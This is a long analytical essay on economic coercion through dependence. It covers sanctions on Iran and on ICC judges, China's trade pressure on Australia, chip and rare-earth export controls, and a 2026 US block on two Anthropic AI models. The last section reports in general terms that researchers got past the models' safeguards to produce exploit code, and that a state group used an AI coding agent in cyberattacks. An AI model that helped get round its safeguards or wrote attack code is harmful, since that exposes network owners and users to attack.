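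Secondary sanctions go further, since they apply even when a foreign company's business with the target country has no link to the United States. The Treasury threatens to shut the company out of American banks and markets. As Eric Lorber put it in the Cato Unbound debate, companies could do business in American financial markets or in Iran, but not both. Such pressure can do more harm than the original embargo. Felbermayr and colleagues cite estimates that it cost Cuba more than losing its trade with the United States did.

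European governments tried to resist American sanctions on Iran after May 2018, when Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear agreement. Under that agreement, Iran had limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Britain, France, Germany and the EU wanted to save the agreement, so they needed to preserve some of the trade Iran had gained. In August 2018 the EU updated its blocking statute, a 1996 law that forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions and lets them sue for damages.

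Large European companies left Iran anyway. The French oil company Total had agreed in 2017 to lead the development of a huge gas field there. In May 2018 it said that American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing, that American shareholders owned over 30% of the company and that its assets in the United States were worth more than $10 billion. It had spent less than €40 million on the Iranian project, so it had far more to lose by defying Washington than by leaving, even if French ministers wanted it to stay.

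The blocking statute was weak because a company can leave a market for any commercial reason and does not have to mention sanctions. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which Deutsche Telekom had cut off the German branch of an Iranian bank. The court said the company could end the contract without giving a reason, but if the evidence suggested that it was obeying American sanctions, it would have to prove otherwise. Judges also had to consider whether enforcing the law would cause disproportionate losses to the company, which earned about half its revenue in the United States.

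In 1982 European companies defied Washington over the Siberian pipeline on their governments' orders, but they already had much of the American technology at stake. In 2018 they stood to lose access to dollars and to the American market, which they needed every day and could not stockpile.

Swift, which is based in Belgium, faced the same choice. It had disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 because EU law required it to. By November 2018 EU law no longer required this, but the US Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, had warned that Swift itself could face sanctions. Swift suspended some Iranian banks that month, saying it was protecting the stability of the global financial system. In this case American pressure was enough on its own, even though Swift is in Europe and European governments objected.

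Britain, France and Germany then set up a company in Paris in January 2019, the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges (INSTEX), to allow trade with Iran without banks having to send money into or out of the country. If a French firm bought Iranian pistachios for €1 million and a German firm sold Iran medicine for the same amount, the French buyer would pay the German seller, and in Iran the buyer of the medicine would pay the pistachio exporter. Germany's clearing system of the 1930s had worked in much the same way.

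INSTEX completed a single transaction, a shipment of medical goods in March 2020, and its owners closed it in early 2023. It had several problems:

- **Too little to offset.** The channel could pay European exporters only if Europeans also bought from Iran. Iran had mainly sold them oil, which INSTEX did not handle, and EU imports from Iran fell from about €10 billion in 2017 to less than €1 billion in 2019.
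- **A narrow purpose.** It began with food and medicine, which American law already allowed.
- **Fear of Washington.** A Treasury official warned in May 2019 that anyone associated with INSTEX could lose access to the American financial system.
- **Little Iranian interest.** Tehran wanted to sell oil, and the European owners accused it of blocking further transactions.

The Iranian case is unusually clear evidence that dependence can override a government's wishes, because the European governments had said what they wanted and passed a law to get it. They lost little economically, since Iran took just over 0.5 per cent of the EU's exports outside the bloc. The political loss was larger, because Europe no longer had its main means of persuading Iran to keep to the agreement's nuclear limits, which Iran began to exceed in July 2019.

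### Judges without bank cards

American sanctions can also reach individuals in allied countries. The International Criminal Court, in The Hague, tries people for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. The United States is not a member and has opposed the court's claim to try citizens of non-member countries.

The United States had earlier put pressure on governments. Morgan and colleagues counted 71 cases between 2000 and 2005 in which it threatened countries to make them promise not to hand Americans over to the International Criminal Court. These were 38% of all the cases in those years that did not concern trade. About a hundred countries signed such agreements, many of them poor recipients of American aid.

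In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Trump authorised sanctions on court officials in February 2025, and by the end of that year the United States had sanctioned eight judges and three prosecutors. The sanctions freeze any assets the officials hold in the United States and forbid American people and companies to provide them with goods or services.

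Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told *Le Monde* that companies such as Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts, and that Expedia had cancelled a hotel booking he had made in France. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, told the Associated Press that she had lost access to her credit cards and that e-books she had bought had disappeared from her device. Some European banks also refused to serve the officials. No European law required them to, but they have the same reason as Total to avoid trouble in the United States.

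The best-known incident concerns the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Khan had lost access to a Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. The two accounts agree that Khan lost the service but differ over who was responsible. Neither supports the claim that Microsoft shut down the whole court's email.

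The court did not withdraw the warrant. Its judges rejected an Israeli request to withdraw it in July 2025, and its appeals chamber rejected another Israeli challenge in December. Three days later Washington sanctioned two of the judges who had voted with the majority. Pressure on individual judges produced no visible concession, although pressure on dozens of governments twenty years earlier had produced signed promises. The pressure on judges may still have discouraged prosecutors from opening new cases, or lawyers and banks from working with the court, but outsiders cannot observe the cases a prosecutor decides not to bring.

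France and the Netherlands could not protect judges living on their territory from American sanctions that both governments opposed. The judges could replace most of the services they lost, and cash and European software still worked. But ordinary life in Europe depends on American card networks and platforms, so an order from Washington could make it much harder without the consent of any European authority.

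### China and Australia

In 2019 China bought almost two-fifths of Australia's exports of goods, a larger share than Germany took from Romania in 1938. In April 2020 the Australian government called for an independent inquiry into the origins of the COVID-19 pandemic. Over the following months China restricted one Australian product after another, affecting exports worth about A$20 billion a year:

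- It suspended imports from four large beef processors and put a duty of 80.5% on barley.
- It imposed duties of up to 218% on wine.
- It informally told companies to stop buying coal, cotton and lobsters, without publishing any rule.

In November 2020 the Chinese embassy gave Australian journalists a list of fourteen grievances. The list included Australia's call for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, its ban on Huawei equipment in its 5G network and its laws against foreign interference. Australia did not reverse any of these policies. In September 2021 it announced a plan to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help, which China strongly opposed.

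Australia's total losses were small because most of the products had other buyers. Barley went to Saudi Arabia, and coal to India, Japan and South Korea. In September 2021 the Australian treasurer, Josh Frydenberg, said that annual sales of the targeted goods to China had fallen by about A$5.4 billion, while sales elsewhere had risen by A$4.4 billion. Winemakers and lobster fishers did much worse, because few other customers would pay Chinese prices. Wine exports to mainland China fell from over A$1 billion a year to almost nothing.

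China also needed Australia. It bought about 60% of its imported iron ore there and never restricted those imports, and high ore prices raised Australia's total exports to China to a record in 2021. A simple trade share was therefore a poor measure of who depended on whom. In Clayton and colleagues' formula, the products China blocked had a high σ, meaning they were easy to sell elsewhere. Blocking iron ore would have hurt Australia most, but China would have had trouble replacing it.

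Relations improved after Australia elected a new government in May 2022. China resumed coal purchases in early 2023, dropped the barley duty that August and the wine duties in March 2024, and agreed to readmit lobsters by the end of that year. In return, Australia suspended its complaints at the World Trade Organization. Its ministers also spoke more cautiously about China, which might count as a small concession, but Australia kept the disputed policies.

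Australia's case suggests that heavy trade with a stronger country is not enough to make a government obey. But Australia was well placed to resist because it is rich, sells goods that the whole world buys, and has a defence treaty with the United States. A poorer country with a single export crop and no ally might have given in. Other governments that saw Australia's wine industry lose its largest market may also have decided to keep quiet about the pandemic.

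Most of this episode would not appear in the Global Sanctions Data Base, which leaves out unofficial boycotts and any measures that World Trade Organization rules allow. China presented its barley and wine duties as ordinary protection against unfairly cheap imports, and it never announced the ban on coal. The datasets therefore cover American pressure, which Washington usually announces, much better than Chinese pressure. They miss China's failures, as in Australia, and any cases in which a quiet warning was enough.

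## Control over chips, minerals and weapons

China could do Australia only limited harm by refusing its coal, because other countries burn coal too. Advanced chips, some refined minerals and fighter aircraft have far fewer makers and few substitutes. Governments restrict access to them through export controls, legal rules that require a licence before goods, software or know-how go to foreigners. The United States also requires licences for many goods that foreign companies make in their own countries.

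### The foreign direct product rule

The foreign direct product rule applies American export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. According to *US Government Hurls Another Export Control Grenade at Huawei*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the rule used to cover only the products of a small set of tightly controlled technologies, and only when they went to a few countries. Two revisions in 2020 widened it to stop one Chinese company, Huawei, from getting advanced chips.

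The United States had already put Huawei on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which nobody may send American goods without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, listed Huawei and 68 affiliates in May 2019, and the number of names had reached 153 by the time of BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). But Huawei designed many of its own chips, and the listing did not stop Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) from making them in Taiwan. BIS therefore extended the rule in May 2020 to chips that Huawei had designed. EMSNow's *U.S. Commerce Department Imposes New Restrictions on Huawei* explains that BIS dropped the design condition in August so that Huawei could not buy another company's standard chips instead.

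BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product (FDP) Rule as it Relates to the Entity List* (2022) sets out how a company anywhere in the world should apply the rule:

1. **Is the product covered?** It is if it comes directly from certain American software or technology, or if a factory made it with essential equipment that does. Testing equipment counts.
2. **Does the seller know that Huawei is involved?** The rule applies if the product will go into something that Huawei makes, buys or orders, or if Huawei is a party to the deal in any role.
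3. **If both answers are yes, the seller needs an American licence.** BIS starts from a presumption that it will refuse, except for some telecoms products below the 5G level.

If a supplier knows that some of its parts will end up with Huawei but cannot find out which ones, it needs a licence for all of them.

TSMC's factories used American machines, so its chips for Huawei met the first test. Its chairman, Mark Liu, said in July 2020 that the company had taken no new orders from Huawei since 15 May and planned to ship it nothing after 14 September, according to Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020). Huawei was its second-largest customer, with 14% of sales in 2019. But the other 86% also depended on American machines, spare parts and software, and Liu expected other clients to use the spare capacity. In 1982 European governments had ordered their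 companies to break American rules over the Siberian pipeline, but Taiwan's government, which relies on American arms, gave TSMC no such order.

### The Netherlands and ASML

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest chip patterns. In 2018 the Dutch government gave it a licence to sell one to a Chinese customer. American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. A foreign product generally falls under American export controls if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value, but Reuters reported that an audit found that ASML's machine fell below that threshold. The United States then lobbied the Dutch government, which let the licence lapse in 2019. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

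A dispute over older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light, took longer to settle. The United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022 and pressed the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. Dutch licensing rules for the more advanced deep ultraviolet models took effect in September 2023 but left out two others, the 1970i and 1980i. That October the United States extended its own controls to those two models when they were bound for advanced Chinese factories, however little American content they contained. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of both models, so ASML applied to it instead of the US government, under much the same restriction.

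The Netherlands may have wanted some of these controls anyway. Its ministers cited military uses of advanced chips, and ASML said in 2023 that a former employee in China had taken technical data. The two older models are better evidence of US pressure, because the Dutch government chose not to control them until Washington did.

ASML's monopoly gave the Netherlands some leverage. American chip companies depend on its machines, so Washington spent years persuading the Dutch to restrict sales to China and accepted a compromise that let ASML keep selling many older models there. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. That December, the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools (BIS, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, 2024) but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had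 adopted similar controls. South Korea got no exemption, although its companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

But ASML also depends on the United States, because the light sources for its EUV machines come from a company it owns in San Diego. A break would therefore have hurt both sides badly. In that situation, an ally with a chokepoint seems to get a say in how a restriction works and a delay before it starts, though the Dutch did not get to decide whether there would be a restriction. In *Why the United States Needs Europe*, Bosticco (2026) makes a related case from the American side, urging Washington to offer allies a stake in new technology instead of exploiting their dependence.

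### AI chips for allies and the Gulf

American controls on AI chips began in October 2022 with China. A year later BIS began to require licences for more than 40 other countries, including the Gulf states, because it feared that the chips would reach China through them. In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have divided the whole world into three groups:

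- Eighteen allies and partners, such as Britain, Japan and Germany, could buy without a national limit.
- About 120 countries could each buy the equivalent of roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2027, with more for governments and companies that accepted American security conditions.
- China, Russia and others under American arms embargoes could buy none.

The rule split the European Union, with ten members in the first group and seventeen in the second. Poland, Portugal and Greece faced a limit despite being in NATO. The European Commission objected at once. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The allies' complaints may not have been decisive, because Nvidia had fought the rule hard and the new administration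 wanted to sell more American technology abroad.

The Gulf states had to bargain for their chips. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, removed Huawei equipment and sold Chinese investments before Microsoft put $1.5 billion into it in April 2024. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced a huge data centre campus, and Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that could let the country import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The Emirates then waited until November, when the United States allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 advanced chips each. Both countries also promised large investments in the United States. They gained access to valuable technology, but the Emirates gave up Chinese suppliers that it had been happy to use.

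The rules in force today date from 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster describes the main changes:

- **Licences by country.** The new rule formally restores the earlier licence requirement for a group of countries that includes the Gulf states. It adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which is an American treaty ally.
- **Remote access.** Chips anywhere in the world need a licence if the seller knows they are for a data centre that rents significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China or other embargoed countries. The threshold works out at only about 760 H100 chips.
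- **The old system.** It rescinds most of the diffusion rule, including planned controls on the parameters of AI models, but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies getting round the chip controls by renting computers in third countries.

Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt from the licence requirement in the five added countries if the seller reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore put advanced chips in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. This helps prevent smuggling, but it also gives those countries a reason to rent compute from American companies, over which Washington has more control.

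### Where the supply chain is narrowest

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration at each stage of the AI supply chain with a version of the index Hirschman devised for trade. This version reaches 10,000 when a market has a single supplier, and American antitrust agencies treat markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| Stage | Leading supplier | Index |
|---|---|---|
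| Use of leading AI models | One company, 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | Three companies, 63% together | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | Three companies, 74% together | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | One company, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
| Cobalt refining | China, 79% | 6,241 |
| Rare-earth processing | China, 90% | 8,100 |
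| Gallium production | China, 99% | 9,804 |

Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises upstream, from finished models to raw materials, but the comparison counts companies for models and chips and countries for minerals. Counted by the countries where developers of frontier models (the most capable systems of their time) are based, the concentration index for models was about 5,500 in 2026, up from about 3,000 in 2023. The 2026 figure is close to that for refined cobalt. The number of competing firms matters more to a company worried about prices, but a government that fears a cut-off should count countries. By that measure, models are also concentrated, and only extremes such as EUV machines and gallium are far more so.

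Another weakness of the model figure is that it comes from one platform, OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models. Its customers may use more Chinese models than others do.

For minerals, the bottleneck is usually refining rather than mining. China refines 79% of the world's cobalt but holds 1.3% of the reserves, and it processes 93% of the world's graphite but holds 32% of the reserves. Other countries could therefore build refineries, but few companies try because an established Chinese producer can undercut them. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all gave up making gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared.

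Gallium makes up so little of a chip's cost that even a large price rise hardly matters to the chipmaker, but running out of it would stop production. Akimitsu argues that the danger with such minerals is losing the supply. The estimates of leverage in earlier sections will miss this danger because they start from how much a country spends on an input, which is almost nothing for gallium.

### What China's rare-earth controls obtained

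Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which are used in the strong magnets in electric motors and missiles. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium. China issued the licences slowly, and within weeks Ford had to stop production at a Chicago plant because it lacked magnets. Some European suppliers also shut production lines, although European governments had not started the dispute.

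The United States responded in late May with its own restrictions, including on the software that Chinese companies use to design chips. After talks in London in June, China promised to speed up licences and the United States lifted the software restrictions.

On 9 October China went much further. It added five more rare earths, and for the first time it claimed control over goods that other countries make with Chinese rare earths, which is what the United States had done with chips. This followed an American rule of 29 September that had extended the Entity List to any company at least half-owned by a listed one. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. After he met China's president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea on 30 October, both sides retreated:

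| China | United States |
|---|---|
| Suspended the October controls for a year | Suspended the half-ownership rule for a year |
| Suspended its 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Cut one tariff on Chinese goods from 20% to 10% |
| Agreed to buy American soybeans | Suspended new fees on Chinese ships |

The tariff and the fees were recent Trump measures, so by dropping them the United States gave up little compared with the year before. Loosening US export controls was a bigger concession, because American officials had long said that the controls protected national security and were not negotiable. China won that concession within five weeks, although its own export controls had probably also hurt Chinese exporters.

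Neither China nor the United States has given up its means of pressure. In November 2026 China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Washington also formalised the extension, according to Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). The April licences for seven elements are still in force, according to the newsletter Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). A ban on selling dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to the American military also remains, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

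The Netherlands came under pressure from both the United States and China that autumn. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, belonged to a listed Chinese company, so the half-ownership rule would have covered it. Dutch court papers show that American officials said in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to win an exemption. On 30 September the Dutch government took powers over the company's decisions, citing fears that its technology would leave Europe. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in Guangdong, which packaged most of its chips, and European carmakers warned that they might have to stop production. China eased the ban after the Trump–Xi meeting, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. This case does not fit well with a model in which boundary countries benefit from rivalry between two hegemons, since each hegemon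 punished the Netherlands for its ties to the other.

### Weapons that need their supplier

A country that buys a modern fighter aircraft depends on its maker for decades. The maker's government can also cut off a buyer before delivery, as the United States did with Turkey. Turkey joined the American-led F-35 programme in 2002, planned to buy 100 of the jets and made hundreds of different parts for them. It also bought S-400 air-defence missiles from Russia. The United States said the S-400's radar could help Russia learn how to detect the F-35, and threatened to expel Turkey from the programme if it took delivery of the missiles. The first missile parts arrived on 12 July 2019, and the United States removed Turkey five days later. Jets that Turkey already formally owned stayed in the United States.

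Turkey kept the missiles despite the threat. When the United States carried it out, the Pentagon had to spend more than $500 million to find other makers for the Turkish parts. Turkey sped up work on its own fighter, the Kaan, which first flew in February 2024 with two American engines. In September 2025 Turkey's foreign minister complained that Congress was holding up licences for more of the engines.

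After the United States suspended help to Ukraine in March 2025, European politicians asked whether it could switch off their F-35s from a distance. The Pentagon office that runs the programme said that there was no "kill switch", and nobody has produced evidence of one. That doesn't prove that none exists, since buyers cannot inspect all of the aircraft's software. But the United States would hardly need one, because it has several documented ways to weaken a fleet:

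- **Parts.** Most users draw spares from a shared global pool that the American government manages.
- **Data.** The jet recognises enemy radars and missiles from files that laboratories in the United States prepare and update. With old files it still flies, but it may not recognise a new threat.
- **Software.** Upgrades and much of the maintenance system come from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, and the Pentagon.

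These would take effect over weeks or months, so they would matter less in a short war than in a long dispute. Israel foresaw the problem and negotiated the right to install its own systems and do its own heavy maintenance. A small real example came during the pause in March 2025, when the United States reportedly stopped updating the equipment that Ukraine's older F-16s use to jam Russian radars, though the aircraft kept flying.

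### How long a cut-off keeps its force

The effect can be quick. In April 2018 the United States banned its companies from supplying ZTE, another Chinese telecoms manufacturer. Within a month, ZTE announced that it had stopped its main operations. Washington lifted the ban after ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine and replace its board.

Huawei had stockpiled chips, which gave it more time, and it had far more money. Its revenue still fell by 29% in 2021, according to Deccan Herald. In 2023 it released the Mate 60, a phone with an advanced chip made in China, which surprised American officials, according to Fortune (2025). By 2025 it was again the best-selling phone brand in China, with 17% of the market according to KrASIA, and its revenue was within about 1% of the 2020 record. Huawei spent 22% of that revenue, roughly $28 billion, on research, an amount few companies or even governments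 could match.

China has not caught up in AI chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million in 2026 against Nvidia's 5.9 million, with less than 4% as much total computing power. Huawei's best chip has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) calculated from satellite images that Huawei's largest AI site, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the biggest American one.

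The two outcomes differ because a phone only needs to be good enough, while AI companies compete with rivals that use Nvidia's latest chips. Because of the ASML controls, Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy EUV machines, and its best process fits about half as many transistors into the same area as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia. Memory is an even tighter limit for now. Epoch AI found that if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

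If anything, these estimates overstate Huawei's independence. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, which Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. These parts delayed the full effect of the cut-off, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

The supplier can also weaken its own cut-off. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, Tom's Hardware reported. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) warned that three million of these chips would give China more computing power than it could make for itself before 2028 or 2029. But Beijing did not want large numbers of them. American rules required Chinese buyers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing told its technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad. Nvidia told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's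 data centre market, according to Tom's Hardware. Beijing's policy is close to what a country that expects coercion should do in Clayton and colleagues' finance model, which is to shut out the foreign service so that its own can grow.

Countries can also reduce their dependence on foreign minerals and weapons, but often only in part. China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan during a dispute in 2010, when Japan bought about 90% of its supply from China. After more than a decade of recycling and investing in an Australian producer, Japan still bought around 60% from China. Akimitsu reports that a new mine takes a decade or more to open after the deposit is discovered, and four to five years to build even at a known deposit. Iran, which had bought 79 American F-14 fighters before its 1979 revolution, kept some of them flying for over forty years with smuggled, copied and salvaged parts,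 but it could never modernise them as the United States did its own.

Such records suggest that a cut-off works best in its first months, then loses force for technology at the level it first blocked. At the frontier, it can stay effective for much longer if the supplier keeps improving. Huawei plans to get around this by stacking layers of circuits, so that it no longer needs the finest printing. Epoch AI expects Huawei's first AI chip made this way in 2030, ten years after TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei.

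## The June 2026 block on foreign use of two AI models

In June 2026 the US government imposed an export control on two models made by Anthropic, an American AI company. According to Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026), it was the first such control aimed at particular models instead of chips or other hardware. The control lasted 18 days and shut out Americans as well as allies. An AI model that runs on its developer's computers can stop working the same evening the supplier cuts off the buyer, while chips, magnets and fighter aircraft keep working for a while.

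### From release to reversal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code that exploits them. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block those uses. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Anthropic had given an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to 200 institutions in 15 countries, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026).

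Anthropic was already on bad terms with Washington. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models "for any lawful purpose", because it wanted to rule out their use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". On 2 June Trump signed an executive order under which developers could let the government vet their strongest models for up to a month before release. Taking part was voluntary (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026).

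On Friday 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic would now need a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text of the letter in News Times (2026). Anthropic says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect at once, and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It switched both models off for everyone that night, including Americans, but kept its older models available.

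Lutnick wrote again on 26 June, allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list covered more than a hundred companies and some government agencies (Zafar, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The dates in the table come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

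| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with access for others still under discussion |

### How the order reached foreigners inside the United States

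Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. BIS normally publishes lists of the goods that need a licence, but it can also tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Outsiders could read this letter only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains.

The order covered foreigners in the United States through the American "deemed export" rule. Under this rule, a company that gives controlled technology or source code to a French engineer in California is treated as exporting it to France. The rule does not apply to American citizens or permanent residents. It usually concerns companies' own staff, but Lutnick applied the idea to anyone who might use Fable 5.

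Lawyers doubted that he could. Fable 5's users send questions and receive answers, but never see the model's parameters or code. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought BIS lacked the power to do so, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

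The government could reply that a model's answers do give the technology away, because a rival can train its own model on a very large number of them, a technique called distillation. The essay in Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because engineers can also laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed export rule exempts finished programs.

The range of countries covered was just as unusual. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in a set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela, but his order applied equally to Britain and Japan. The other, from a 2018 law, allows temporary controls on emerging technologies. An export control expert told the Miami Herald that the Commerce Department had never used that provision before.

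Members of Congress questioned the new use of export powers in a letter of 18 June, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). Five days later an American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and the government lifted it a week after that. Whether using a model counts as an export matters to other countries too, because if a court ruled that it does not, Washington would need a new law to repeat the order. But Anthropic obeyed within hours, and a court would take much longer to decide whether it had to.

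### The suspected way round the safeguards

Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company had claimed it could "jailbreak" Mythos, or get round its safeguards with unusual prompts. The official said the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences.

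Anthropic later identified the other company as Amazon, whose researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could all write the same code when given the same task. If so, the order kept allies from using a model because of an ability that China already had.

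Much of this rests on Anthropic's word. No outside tester has published a repeat of the comparison with weaker models. Anthropic also said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's testers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, thought its safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing that month, so it had a strong reason to present the flaw as minor.

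The two sides also give different accounts of the release. A person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved it, while the official cited by Axios said Anthropic had been asked to wait. Both accounts could be true if different offices were involved. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

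Anthropic added a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. It promised the US government earlier access to its strongest models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks and computing power for official tests. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The only visible concessions came from an American company. Foreign users regained access to the model, but their governments had no part in negotiating its safeguards.

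### Who lost access, and what allies asked for

Most users could switch the same day to a model that still worked, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so they lost only the difference between the best model and the next best. Organisations defending computer networks stood to lose more, because Anthropic rated Mythos 5 above every other model at finding security flaws.

Governments cared most about the models' use in cyber security. *Sovereign by necessity?*, by Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey, explains why. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations, and the AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that over eighteen months, the best public models went from making almost no progress in attacking a simulated company network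 to completing more than half of the attack, at about £65 an attempt. A defender with a stronger model might find the weaknesses first. But Woodward and Rogoyski add that most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems, so the danger of losing access to the models lies mainly in the future.

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met at Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for British people and companies to be exempted from the block. An American official told the New York Post that exempting any country would be "completely illogical", according to Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the release.

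Newsday (2026) reported that Macron urged Washington not to keep the best AI to itself and warned that American companies could lose value if they switched off access. He also discussed ways around the ban with Amodei, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said Europe was a trusted partner and not a security risk (Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026)).

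These appeals turned into a proposal to exempt "trusted partners", either countries or companies, from the ban. Delegates raised it with Lutnick at the opening dinner, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The joint statement asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study the effects of frontier AI, while talks on the partner scheme continued (techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026)). When Lutnick exempted trusted partners nine days later, Anthropic described them as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

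Anthropic's choice of Glasswing partners had kept European banks from using Mythos before any US export control existed. Reuters noted that no European bank had ever had access to the model, and the EU had been seeking it to study the risks.

### Pax Silica without guarantees

While the models were still off, the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. Its members already included Australia, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Britain. The EU signed at the State Department on 23 June, according to ICLE's *Europe Should Build AI Leverage, Not an AI Wall*.

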